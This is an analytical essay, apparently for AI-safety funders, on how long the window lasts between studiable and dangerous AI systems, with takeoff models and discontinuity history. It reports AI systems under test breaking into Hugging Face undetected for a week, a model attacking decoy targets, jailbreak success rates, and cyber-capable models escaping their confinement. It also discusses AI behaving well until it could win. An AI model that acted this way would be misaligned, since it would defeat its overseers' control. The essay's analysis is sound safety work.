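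The most important condition for AI safety is that protection must speed up along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which technology multiplies the hazard while protection, which improves only with calendar time, divides it by (1 + t)². If technology grows in proportion to (1 + t)^k, humanity may survive when k is below 1, but when k is above 1 the total hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain. AI safety resembles this counterexample to the extent that safety research takes a fixed number of months whatever AI can do. It is closer to the main result if AI labour speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up capability research. The studies of automated researchers suggest that an equal speedup is plausible for failures with good benchmarks and doubtful for open-ended questions. The argument is therefore a weak reason to speed up AI alone,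 though it counts against assuming that a longer window must be safer.

### The cases of 2026

In July 2026, AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't find out until a week later. One of the systems was GPT-5.6 Sol, and another was an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Afterwards, OpenAI paused some training, added monitoring and isolated its test environments more strictly.

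The systems crossed a boundary when they had the opportunity and caused harm, but nothing in the reports suggests that they could have threatened humanity. The incident is evidence that the window is open for containment research, because it exposed a real failure and the harm was survivable. The week's delay is still alarming. In Gan's scenario, an unnoticed week adds about 0.1% to the risk of catastrophe at the starting hazard and about 24% at the final hazard.

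Astra, which took no part in the Hugging Face incident, is the first model that OpenAI has designated Critical under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said that the company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it had. Given suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find previously unknown security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without step-by-step human direction. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold* adds that a model also qualifies if it can carry out a complete attack on a hardened target given only a high-level instruction.

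Critical isn't the same as existentially dangerous, because breaking into computers doesn't by itself end humanity. But this skill can give a capable model the opportunity to escape control. Developers confine AI systems with other computer systems, and a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems may find them in its own confinement. Astra is therefore the clearest sign among the 2026 cases that the window for loss of control is closing.

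Astra's disposition seems better than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In comparable tests without production safeguards, Sol tried to reach decoy targets 56% of the time, while Astra stayed within its task, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. In tests of attempts to get around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for Sol. The protection is much weaker against a user who can keep trying. If attempts were independent, a user who made ten would get past Astra's refusals at least once about 59% of the time. OpenAI planned to give its advanced cyber features first to a small group of testers, which limits the opportunity for misuse.

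Anthropic's thresholds concern help with chemical and biological weapons, with CB-1 covering known weapons and CB-2 covering novel ones. In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In September, it concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 hadn't reached CB-2 either, meaning that the model couldn't replace the extremely specialised expertise a well-resourced team would need. By the company's assessment, the window for this kind of misuse is still open. A model would probably cross CB-2 before it became existentially dangerous, since even a novel weapon needn't threaten everyone, so the threshold is useful as a warning.

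The CB-2 threshold is not precise, however. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the assessment depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had introduced its newest automated test for CB-2 in May, with an earlier model. The threshold's wording has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 once described help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, but now requires a model to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model could plausibly meet the older description and not the newer one.

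*Section 2*, a set of notes on an earlier Mythos model, explains that, since February, the company has also put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk. This fits how danger rises, but it gives an outside funder a less definite signal. The notes add that concluding catastrophic risk was low involved judgment calls, because the model had reached the top of the scale on many concrete tests.

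Better tests may not show exactly when a system becomes dangerous either. Bostrom models a safety test that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of causing catastrophe. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80%, so a single pass hardly distinguishes them. Such tests are much better at identifying systems with a very high risk.

These cases suggest that the window is open, because researchers can already study many safety questions on existing AI systems and those systems don't yet pose an existential danger overall. This conclusion relies heavily on companies' assessments of their own models. If no company has announced that its model is dangerous, a funder shouldn't treat that as proof that there is plenty of time left.

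### When the most informative systems are already dangerous

For some risks, AI systems may become dangerous as soon as they are useful to study. For example, the systems best suited to studying the deception of less capable overseers could be dangerous from the start. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once developers have a system that qualifies as artificial general intelligence. He expects very rapid progress in the first weeks or months, because researchers can finally examine the real system, followed by about a year of fast progress and then a return to roughly the earlier pace.

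If he is right, much of the best research happens after the window closes, when mistakes can also do more harm. In an interview Tom Reed summarised, his guest pointed out that developers who produce a weak model can notice and try again, whereas a serious enough alignment failure may be irreversible.

Bostrom proposes studying the system before deploying it. Researchers would run it in constrained environments, raise its capabilities slowly and use it to help with safety work. The window for these questions would then be the time between building the system and releasing it, and would last as long as developers were willing to delay the release.

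Whether studying a system before release reduces the total risk depends on how well it is confined. Suppose a system would create a hazard of 10% a month if it were free, and releasing it today carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. Six months of study would cut that release risk to 10%. The total risk would be about 13% if confinement removed 95% of the hazard during those months, but about 33% if it removed only half, making immediate release safer. In this example, studying first is safer if confinement removes more than about 80% of the hazard.

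Bostrom's reply is convincing when confinement is that good, but the Hugging Face incident shows that no one should assume it is, even with systems far from existentially dangerous. Research on models with deliberately trained faults can cover some of the same questions at much lower risk, but it can't show whether a more capable system has found an unanticipated way to hide. Containment is therefore a poor reason to hold money in reserve. It has to work before researchers can safely study the most informative systems, so funders need to pay for it while the available systems are still too weak to do irreparable damage.

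## How takeoff speed sets the length of the window

Both edges of the window are levels of capability, but a funder has to plan in months. Converting one into the other means dividing the gap between the edges by the speed at which AI systems cross it:

length of the window = gap in capability / rate of progress

A rough measure of the gap is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates by combining results from many benchmarks into a single score. The best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year. If, for illustration, the first dangerous system scores 10 points higher than the first studiable one, the window lasts 8 months at that rate and 2.7 months at three times that rate. A foundation that takes four months to approve a grant could use half of the longer window and none of the shorter one.

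A funder who is unsure of the speed shouldn't simply plan on the average. If 15 and 45 points a year are equally likely, the window will last either 8 months or about 2.7 months, not a length in between. The average speed of 30 points a year gives a window of 4 months, but the average length is 5.3 months because the slow case lasts so much longer.

No one has located either edge of the window on the index, and a ten-point gap between weak systems may not mean the same change in danger as a ten-point gap between strong ones. The formula is more useful for showing how takeoff speed affects the window's length than for predicting that length.

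### When AI speeds up its own development

Progress may speed up, because AI systems already do some of the research that produces their successors. A better system helps developers write code and run experiments, so the next improvement arrives sooner and helps them even more. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, and experiments need computing power, which extra AI labour can't immediately supply.

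The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) separates coding from research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Once AI does all the coding, a company can run experiments faster, but it soon runs short of computing power for them. Further gains then come mostly from choosing better experiments.

Let b be how long one doubling of AI's boost to research takes, divided by how long the previous doubling took. If b is below 1, the doublings get faster. With the project's median settings, b is 1.2 when taste is the only thing improving, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. But b is below 1 in 38% of the simulations and below 0.7 in 17%.

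Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Five doublings take about 17 months if b is 0.7 and about 45 months if b is 1.2. If the window covers only the last two, it lasts 3.5 months in the first case and nearly 23 in the second. The whole takeoff is less than three times as long, while the window is more than six times as long. (Actual takeoffs should be faster than these figures at either value of b, since companies keep adding computing power and better coding still helps a little.)

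### A path through an 18-month takeoff

In Gan's 18-month scenario, capability, F, runs from 0 at the start, when AI has just automated software engineering, to 1 at the end. Computing power doubles every six months, so it grows eightfold. Quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles research speed, so the eightfold growth makes research about 2.8 times as fast. Improvements in the AI systems themselves make it another ten times as fast, for a total increase of about 28-fold.

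With those values, Gan's closed-form solution for the month t at which AI reaches capability F simplifies to

t = 12 × log₂[1 + 2.03 × (1 − 10^(−F))]

The 12 is the number of months in which growing computing power alone would double research speed, and the 2.03 makes the whole path last 18 months. If the window opens a quarter of the way along the range and closes three quarters of the way along, it lasts about 6 months. The expression in square brackets is 1.89 at F = 0.25, which gives t = 11.0, and 2.67 at F = 0.75, which gives t = 17.0.

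| Part of the capability range | Months in an 18-month takeoff | Months in a 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 11.0 | 25.7 |
| Second quarter | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| Third quarter | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Last quarter | 1.0 | 1.4 |

At a constant speed, any half of the range would take 9 months. On this path, the lower half takes 15.1 months, the middle half 6.0 and the upper half 2.9. People who agree about the speed of takeoff and the size of the gap could therefore still disagree fivefold about the length of the window, because they put its edges in different places.

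The opening edge matters more here than the closing one. Moving the opening from 0.25 to 0.15 adds almost three months to the window, and moving it to 0.35 removes two. Moving the closing edge by the same amount in either direction changes the length by only about half a month. A funder who wants to know how long the window will last should therefore put more effort into finding out when research becomes useful than into dating the first dangerous system precisely. (Dating the danger is still essential for other reasons, including knowing when to stop an experiment.)

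Acceleration also makes it easy to overestimate the time left. If a funder assumed that progress would continue at the speed it had when this window opened, they would expect the window to last 12 months instead of 6.

In the last column of the table, the takeoff lasts 36 months and Gan's other assumptions are unchanged. Doubling the takeoff lengthens the window between the same two edges only from 6 months to 9. Nearly all of the other 15 extra months come before the window opens. A takeoff that is twice as slow therefore doesn't necessarily give the reserve twice as long to work.

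These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the 18 months from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives the figure only as an example and describes takeoff speed as very uncertain. The capability scale is also a modelling choice. Each equal step along it multiplies research speed by the same factor. At the quarter point, AI makes research 1.8 times as fast as at the start with the same computing power, and at the three-quarter point, 5.6 times as fast. Nobody knows whether systems become studiable or dangerous at those levels.

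For questions that researchers can already study, such as reward hacking, the window also includes all the time left before takeoff begins. The six-month figure applies only to questions that they can first study once takeoff is well under way. Those questions are the best reason to hold money in reserve, but they leave little time to spend it.

### Slowing progress at the right point

Governments and companies can change the speed of takeoff, but how much a slowdown lengthens the window depends on when the extra months come. Suppose a rule halved the share of computing power that companies spend on capability research, from 50% to 25%, throughout Gan's takeoff. Solving the equations again shows that the window, which opens at the quarter point, would open about three months later. It would lengthen only from 6.0 to 6.9 months, because growing computing power gradually makes up for the smaller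 share.

The AI Futures Project makes the same criticism of fixed limits on research computing power, which gain most of their time at fairly low capability levels. Time late in takeoff is worth more because more capable AI can help with alignment and governance. One of the project's alternatives would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The project expects this rule to allow faster progress than the fixed limits at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones, which is a better distribution of the delay from a funder's point of view.

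The project's preferred rule would limit the risk each company may create, so that development slows most when the danger is greatest. This could lengthen the window considerably, but only if outside assessors can judge the risk accurately while companies press them to approve the next system. A funder shouldn't count on the extra months until a government has adopted such a rule and shown it can enforce it.

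### Forecasts with different endpoints

Takeoff forecasts are often less comparable than they look. In January 2023, Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, published a model of how AI would speed up its own development. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, he expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI to follow within 1 to 12 months. These percentages describe what AI is able to do, and businesses might take much longer to hand over the work.

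Davidson's model is an elaborate way of dividing a gap by a rate. It measures the gap in effective compute, which is the computing power used for training, adjusted for better algorithms. He estimated the gap at between one and nine factors of ten, with the most weight around four. Crossing four factors of ten in three years takes average growth of about 22-fold a year. At that rate, one factor of ten would take nine months and nine would take nearly seven years. His uncertainty about the gap alone therefore allowed for either a rushed research programme or a fairly relaxed one.

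The final stage is short because so many AI workers would be available. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so a developer that could train human-level AI could then run perhaps 100 million copies. In Davidson's example, the first doubling of AI software quality at that point takes about four million years of human research, which that many copies would complete in about a month.

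This assumes that the copies can work in parallel without waiting for experiments, new chips or one another. The rapid acceleration disappears from Davidson's model if adding workers brings almost no benefit, or if the tasks that AI can't do delay all the rest. Astral Codex Ten said the settings needed to remove the acceleration didn't seem to match what economists observe elsewhere, but acknowledged that 100 million disembodied researchers would be an unusual workforce. That level of confidence seems right, because evidence from ordinary industries is a weak guide to such a large and sudden increase in one kind of labour.

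Davidson's estimates are now largely out of date. His model put human-level AI around 2040, but computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed. The AI Futures Project notes that updating the model for this moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. In his framework, takeoff is also faster if human-level AI requires less computing power, so the three-year figure may have been too long.

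More recently, Davidson and his colleague Houlden at Forethought, a research group, studied how fast AI could improve its own software without any more computing power. They rely mainly on past gains in how efficiently AI systems reach a given level of performance. The AI Futures Project prefers to estimate research taste directly and allows computing power to keep growing during takeoff. Leaving out that growth should make takeoff look slower, other things being equal, so a funder can't compare the two approaches without correcting for it.

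In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, estimated a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive less than a year after AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff, and a 60% chance that it would arrive less than three years after. The project defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. With his settings, the model alone gave 26% and 43%. He raised both figures partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy, and partly because companies with abundant AI labour could move to research that needs less computing power.

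If the window took up a third of that period, as it does in the 18-month example, it would have a 30% chance of lasting less than four months and a 40% chance of lasting more than a year. These figures are rough, because most of the extra time in a slower takeoff could come before the window. Even so, the range is too wide to base a spending plan on a single central estimate of the window's length. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, also adjusted the model's results towards faster takeoff, though he trusted the model less on takeoff than on the date when takeoff would begin.

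Sceptics question whether takeoff will be fast. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan disagree about how much the outside world will slow AI down. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, argues that AI has to learn many tasks inside real organisations, where mistakes are expensive and customers don't want to be test subjects. More computing power alone, he says, won't make AI reliable at these tasks. He expects AI to transform the economy over decades, whatever happens inside AI companies.

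Cotra replies that companies might first apply AI almost exclusively to AI research, so outsiders would see little until the systems were already very capable. The transition could then take only a few years. Slow adoption by users such as hospitals and law firms delays the point when AI has replaced the last job, but not the point when it first has explosive consequences. Harmful uses, in particular, can happen before regulators approve AI or cautious customers adopt it.

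Cotra's distinction is the important one for the length of the window, because slow adoption doesn't keep the window open if a company already has a dangerous system in its own data centre. Narayanan's argument lengthens the window only if AI also needs slow, real-world learning to acquire the dangerous abilities. AI may well need such learning to run a business, but it is harder to believe that it needs it to write software or find security flaws, since a computer can generate and check much of the practice material. Narayanan agrees that strong transfer from games or simulations to open-ended tasks would count against his argument, and that evidence of AI companies deferring to their systems across broad areas would substantially change his mind.

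### What measured progress can reveal

The Epoch index has risen by a fairly steady 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, faster than before but with no clear sign of further acceleration. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a different measure called the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes half of the time. The horizon doubled about every seven months over the longer record, but recently it has doubled about every four months or less.

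Suppose a studiable system can do tasks that take a person one working week, and a dangerous one can do tasks that take 64 weeks. The gap is six doublings in task length, which would take 42 months at the older rate of seven months per doubling and 24 months at the newer rate of four. If the first doubling took four months and each one after it took 10% less time than the last, the total would be about 19 months. The one-week and 64-week thresholds are invented, but the comparison shows how much a funder's estimate of the window depends on whether the recent rate holds, speeds up or returns to the older one.

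METR (2026) notes that in the AI Futures Project's model, changing the one setting that controls whether successive doublings get easier could move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. It concludes that time horizon is probably too poorly defined to determine this setting, and that rough measurements of how much AI speeds up people's work would narrow the range more. The note is about when takeoff starts, not how long it lasts, but the same uncertainty affects any window measured in doublings.

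Kokotajlo lists further problems with the measure. The people whose times METR used for the longer tasks may have been more skilled than those who did the shorter ones. Because of the way METR fits its curve, a system that improves on some tasks can end up with a shorter measured horizon. Longer tasks also cost far more to build and test, and he worried that METR would have to give up by 2027. That worry has proved reasonable. By May 2026, METR considered values above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks, so the measure is failing at about the point where funders would most like to use it.

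Increased use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, could also explain the recent speedup without takeoff. From 2024, companies greatly increased the computing power they used for it, but they can't keep doing so at that rate once it makes up most of their training. Kokotajlo therefore thought it more likely than not that growth would slow again, although he considered it plausible that a lasting acceleration was beginning.

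Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the speed of AI progress. This is reassuring about the present, but it is weaker evidence about the future. On Gan's path, progress doesn't reach twice its starting speed until about month 7, and after six months AI has covered only a tenth of the capability range. If researchers then needed three months to confirm that the doubling was sustained, they would finish around month 10. If the window begins a quarter of the way through the range, that would be one month before it opens.

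So the measurements are consistent with takeoff being years away, but they would also be consistent with the early months of takeoff. A funder who waits for a clear change in the trend before preparing to spend may learn about the window at about the time it opens. If progress is much less smooth than any of these curves, even the early signs might be missing.

### Whether an early takeoff would be a slow one

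If months during takeoff are worth more than months before it, an earlier start could be worth accepting in exchange for a slower takeoff. Some argue on this basis that the safest takeoff would begin early and proceed slowly, a view Altman endorsed in his 2023 statement on OpenAI's plans. Researchers could experiment on powerful systems for longer and use each generation to help align the next. Governments, which tend to respond to technology they can already see, would have more time to act.

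Suppose one month inside the window yields as much research as three months before it, a ratio within the range judged most plausible earlier. Starting takeoff a year sooner is then worthwhile only if it lengthens the window by more than four months. If a month inside is worth five before it, the threshold falls to 2.4 months. So even if time during takeoff is more valuable, an early start helps only if it adds enough of that time. The assumption that it would is the weakest premise in the argument.

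The case against waiting is that few companies now lead the field, they know of the risks, and they might still be able to coordinate. Waiting could also create a computing overhang, a stock of unused computing power that someone could suddenly apply to AI. More companies and more spare chips would both make a slow takeoff harder to arrange.

The AI Futures Project found the opposite pattern in its model. Among simulations that reach superhuman coding in 2027, 35% have doublings that shorten at least as quickly as b = 0.7, compared with 17% of all simulations. One reason is that if automation speeds up research a great deal, takeoff both starts earlier and goes faster. The project also assumed that when AI's coding ability improves quickly, its research taste tends to as well, so part of the pattern comes from the model's assumptions rather than from evidence.

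Kokotajlo wasn't sure the pattern was right. He thought a late takeoff might be extremely fast because so much computing power would have accumulated by then, which is close to the overhang argument. But even if he is right, early takeoffs won't necessarily be slow. Companies can influence when takeoff begins more easily than how fast it goes, and a company that hurries in the hope of a slow takeoff could end up with less time both before the window and inside it.

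For a foundation, the possible link between an early start and a fast takeoff matters more than whether hurrying is wise. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project said its timelines had shortened, and Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for fully automated coding, which had been late 2029. If early takeoffs tend to be fast, shorter timelines mean a shorter expected window as well as less time to prepare for it. Suppose an early takeoff gives a 3-month window and a late one gives 24 months, and the two are equally likely. The average is 13.5 months, but a foundation that prepares for the average will be least ready in the early case, when it has the least time to adjust.

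## Whether a sudden jump could remove the window

However fast takeoff is, researchers will have something to study as long as developers build systems at the levels in between. A discontinuity could deprive them of those systems. It is a gain, made in a single step, that is far larger than the preceding trend predicts. Suppose again that the first dangerous system scores 10 points higher on the Epoch index than the first studiable one. If each new model adds 3 points, about three models fall inside the window. Tripling the pace leaves researchers the same three models and a third of the time. But if the model that crosses the opening edge is 20 points better than its predecessor, there is an even chance that it crosses the closing edge too, and then there is no window at all. (This assumes that the predecessor was equally likely to be at any point within 20 points below the opening edge.)

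Whether a gain counts as a discontinuity depends on the trend people expected. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), a survey of past technologies, measures a gain by how many years early it came. If a quantity has been growing by 2 units a year and then gains 200 units in five years, it has made a hundred years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. The *Great Eastern*, a giant nineteenth-century steamship, came about 400 years early if ship sizes were expected to grow exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years early if the expected trend included the fact that the growth rate was itself rising. Some apparent jumps in AI may likewise be acceleration that observers failed to extrapolate.

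### Four routes to a missing window

A new training method could start a new trend well above the old one. Something similar happened with superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. The highest known superconducting temperature rose from about 4 kelvin in 1911 to about 30 in 1986. A year later, a material from a newly discovered family superconducted above 90. In AI, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) credits the first real progress on an earlier puzzle test to a new method in which models reason at length before answering. Making models larger had barely improved scores on its own.

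Developers could also suddenly make better use of computing power they already own. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year, while the amount needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Together, these trends multiply effective computing power about elevenfold a year. A discovery that made existing chips ten times as effective would therefore produce about 11 months of ordinary progress at once, which is longer than many of the windows considered so far.

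A model may already have a capability that no one has detected. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a variant of one of its games, the model scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness, which is software that researchers had built to help it play. On another game it scored 0% with and without the harness. Google DeepMind worries that outsiders could discover such a technique for a model already on sale, because users everywhere would gain an ability that no one had tested for safety. In that case, the window might have existed but would have closed before a funder knew to spend the reserve.

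In the remaining route, the underlying ability improves smoothly but crosses a threshold at which its effects change sharply. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of crossing the Atlantic. Aircraft gradually became faster, but this did not affect the transatlantic speed record until 1919, when one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The record then roughly quadrupled. A long plan carried out by an AI system could have a similar threshold. If a plan has 100 steps and every one must succeed, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the plan 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the plan 37% of the time, and at 99.9% per step, 90% of the time.

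Someone who watches the underlying trend can see such a threshold coming. Grace thinks people could plausibly have predicted the leap in speed from intercontinental missiles, because rockets were improving faster than planes and could only cross an ocean by going very fast. A developer would get a similar warning from measuring success on single steps, but not from measuring only completed plans.

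*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues that certain important capabilities are either present or absent, much as a machine either is or isn't Turing-complete (able, in principle, to carry out any computation). Even so, gaining such a capability needn't cause a sudden jump in what a system achieves, because the system may at first be too slow or unreliable to do much with it.

### How often technologies have jumped

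AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs, looking for gains worth more than ten years of earlier progress. It called a gain large if it was worth at least a hundred years of progress, and robust if it clearly departed from a well-established trend. Twelve of the trends had at least one large, robust gain. Ten events caused all of these gains, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph.

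Large, robust jumps were only 1.4% of new data points but made up 14% of all the progress. The 14% figure is more relevant to a funder because the window is a range of capability, and a jump that covers more of the scale is more likely to pass over any given range.

The figure is probably too high for general AI capability. AI Impacts chose trends because they looked likely to jump, and it calls its results a loose upper bound. Trends in narrow product features, such as the size of ships, also averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for all the others. The six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had no large discontinuities. Developers try to improve AI's general ability directly, and when many teams work on many parts of a problem, the other parts usually limit how much a breakthrough in one part helps.

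But the survey could also miss jumps that matter here, because it counted only gains worth at least ten years of progress, while the window may last a few months. Grace reports no discontinuity in either of the two AI trends, image recognition and chess. Yet the image-recognition system AlexNet was a few years ahead of its trend, and the best chess program in 2008 was four years ahead. Both gains were too small to count, but a gain of either size in general capability could skip the entire window.

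Progress also tends to speed up after a jump. Fifteen of the trends had at least one sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those, a change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace offers this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump that stopped just short of the window's closing edge would still be bad news, because AI might then reach that edge faster than earlier progress suggested.

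### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities, which are absent from smaller language models, present in larger ones and impossible to predict by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. If dangerous abilities emerged in this way, studying weaker systems would give no warning of them.

The following year, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that most of these leaps came from how researchers had scored the tests. Many tests gave credit only if the whole answer was exactly right. As with the hundred-step plan, steady improvement on each part barely shows until nearly every part is correct. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, progress looked much smoother. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues returned to the original cases and found that they could predict the supposedly emergent abilities accurately. Part of the trouble had been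 too few data points, because a smooth curve can look like a sudden jump when there are only five models spread across a huge range of sizes.

Google DeepMind looked for cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% accuracy in one step and found only a few. It describes two, one on arithmetic word problems and one on a reasoning test chosen to be hard for language models, and each involved about ten times more training compute. Developers who test models at closer intervals are therefore less likely to be surprised.

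The later findings make unpredictable leaps in raw ability less likely, but a steady rise in ability could still make a system suddenly dangerous once it crosses a threshold. DeepMind concedes in its own report that people usually care about the all-or-nothing result, and that researchers may find a measure showing smooth progress only after the leap has happened. Someone defending a computer network gains little from learning that an attacker's partial-credit score had been rising steadily.

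### ARC-AGI-3 and the Epoch index

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games that come without instructions, so players must work out both the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation included only games that at least two of ten ordinary people had completed on first seeing them. When it released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the harness the Foundation uses to compare models. The same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that included OpenAI's own methods for managing context.

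The Epoch index shows no comparable leap. Astra scored 167, which is 17 points more than GPT-5 scored 13 months earlier. That is about 16 points a year, close to the trend since 2024.

Part of the contrast comes from how ARC-AGI-3 is scored. The score for each level is the square of the system's efficiency relative to a person's, and the Foundation stops any system that uses more than five times the human number of actions. If a person needs 10 actions, a system that needs 100 scores zero because the Foundation stops it after 50. A system that needs 50 scores 4%, one that needs 25 scores 16%, and one that averages 12.5 scores 64%. Halving the number of actions three times is steady improvement, but it raises the score from zero to about Astra's level. Failing an early level also prevents a system from reaching the later levels, which count for more.

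Low scores can hide progress in another way. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which describes the preceding test in the series, treats scores below 5% on that test as probably noise, so a score near zero doesn't show that a system is far from succeeding.

These details make the leap look more abrupt, but Astra really can play unfamiliar games far more efficiently than the systems of March could. General capability can stay on trend despite such an improvement, because a broad index combines many abilities. In a plain average of 40 tests, a 60-point leap on one test adds only 1.5 points. Epoch's method is more complicated, but the same principle applies. A developer can also train for one kind of test, and the Foundation believes this happened with its two earlier tests, whether deliberately or not.

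A steady trend in the index is reassuring only if danger depends on general ability. Astra stayed on that trend and still reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyber capabilities. Google DeepMind considers a narrow jump tolerable because a system's other weaknesses will usually stop it from doing serious harm. That holds only while those weaknesses last. If a catastrophe requires five abilities, a leap in one is decisive only for a system that already has the other four. Narrow jumps therefore become more dangerous as general capability rises, even if they become no more common.

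ARC-AGI-3 also gives a rough idea of how little time a narrow leap might leave. If Claude Opus 5 had been the first system worth studying for some dangerous ability and Astra the first dangerous one, the window would have lasted about six weeks. At least one system came between them, so this was not a single step from failure to success.

### Whether earlier study can settle the question

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that smooth progress would not solve the problem. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* claims, in the summary given by *IABIED Book Review*, that human extinction is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligent AI soon. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes their analogy of a ladder climbed in the dark. Each rung brings a greater reward, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and no one can see which rung is the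 top.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, argues that people can learn from an experiment only if they survive it. Every experiment they learn from must therefore involve a system that couldn't have defeated humanity, and the first real test comes when a system could. A system that can tell whether it would win has a reason to behave well until then, so its good behaviour doesn't show that it is safe, just as repaying a ten-dollar loan doesn't show that someone can be trusted with a billion. He adds that this problem can arise even if the change is gradual. German troops invaded France in 1940 one unit after another, but the French had no time to rebuild their defences between units.

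His space examples show how safety measures can fail even when engineers understand the machinery well. NASA built the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates from Earth so that engineers could correct mistakes after launch. In 1982, one of these updates, meant to protect the battery, overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could no longer receive corrections.

The argument is convincing against the hope that tests on weaker systems will prove a dangerous one safe, but less convincing as a reason not to study weaker systems. Research that raised the chance of getting the first real test right from 40% to 60% would be extremely valuable even if it proved nothing. Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from earlier systems but doubts that they'll learn enough. Several commenters on his essay see this as a disagreement over how much knowledge transfers, and they point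 out that his historical cases can't be used to measure that for AI. The researcher Sam Marks, in one of the replies Yudkowsky is arguing against, says that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are any good at it, which would give researchers some chances to learn.

His examples are also mostly failures. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* makes the same complaint about the book, which discusses accidents in reactors and spacecraft but not the many reactors and spacecraft that worked. Having only one chance also doesn't by itself make success unlikely. Germany had only one chance when it invaded France in 1940, and it succeeded.

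Google DeepMind's safety plan makes the opposite assumption, which it calls approximate continuity, that general capabilities will grow fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort. If so, developers can test their safety methods as they go and prepare for the next level of capability before reaching it. Surprises are acceptable if they are rare, confined to narrow abilities and too small to take a system from complete failure to reliable success. *Continuity Assumptions* likewise argues that continuity would produce helpful intermediate systems, including some that attempt deception but do it badly.

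The evidence for smooth general progress is fairly good but imprecise. One study that DeepMind cites predicted combined benchmark scores after a tenfold increase in computing power with errors of up to 20 percentage points. The Epoch index also supports smooth progress. The gain on ARC-AGI-3 seems compatible with it too, since that gain was narrow and spread over at least two steps. But DeepMind has a commercial interest in being able to learn safely as it builds, so its judgment shouldn't carry much weight apart from the evidence.

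For a funder, the larger problem is that DeepMind measures continuity against inputs instead of time. DeepMind expects that once AI can do expert-level AI research, capability could well jump within a short period because research effort would jump too. It hopes that AI will speed up safety planning by a similar amount. But a foundation whose board meets every three months won't speed up in the same way, so progress that looks smooth to a developer could look like a jump to the foundation.

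### The probability of no usable window

The usable window is the part of the window in which a given funder's money can actually produce research. Leaving aside the funder's own delays, there might be no such period because AI crosses it too abruptly, or because nothing learned beforehand holds for dangerous systems. If J is the chance of an abrupt crossing and T is the chance that too little transfers, and the two are independent, then

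probability of no usable window = 1 − (1 − J) × (1 − T)

If someone accepts approximate continuity, 10% is a reasonable value for J. The historical 14% is too high for large jumps in general capability, but smaller jumps and narrow or hidden abilities add to the risk. If T is 5%, the combined probability is about 15%. J hardly matters on Yudkowsky's view. He gives no figure for T, but 90% seems a fair reading of his argument, which makes the combined probability 90% if progress is perfectly smooth and 91% if J is 10%.

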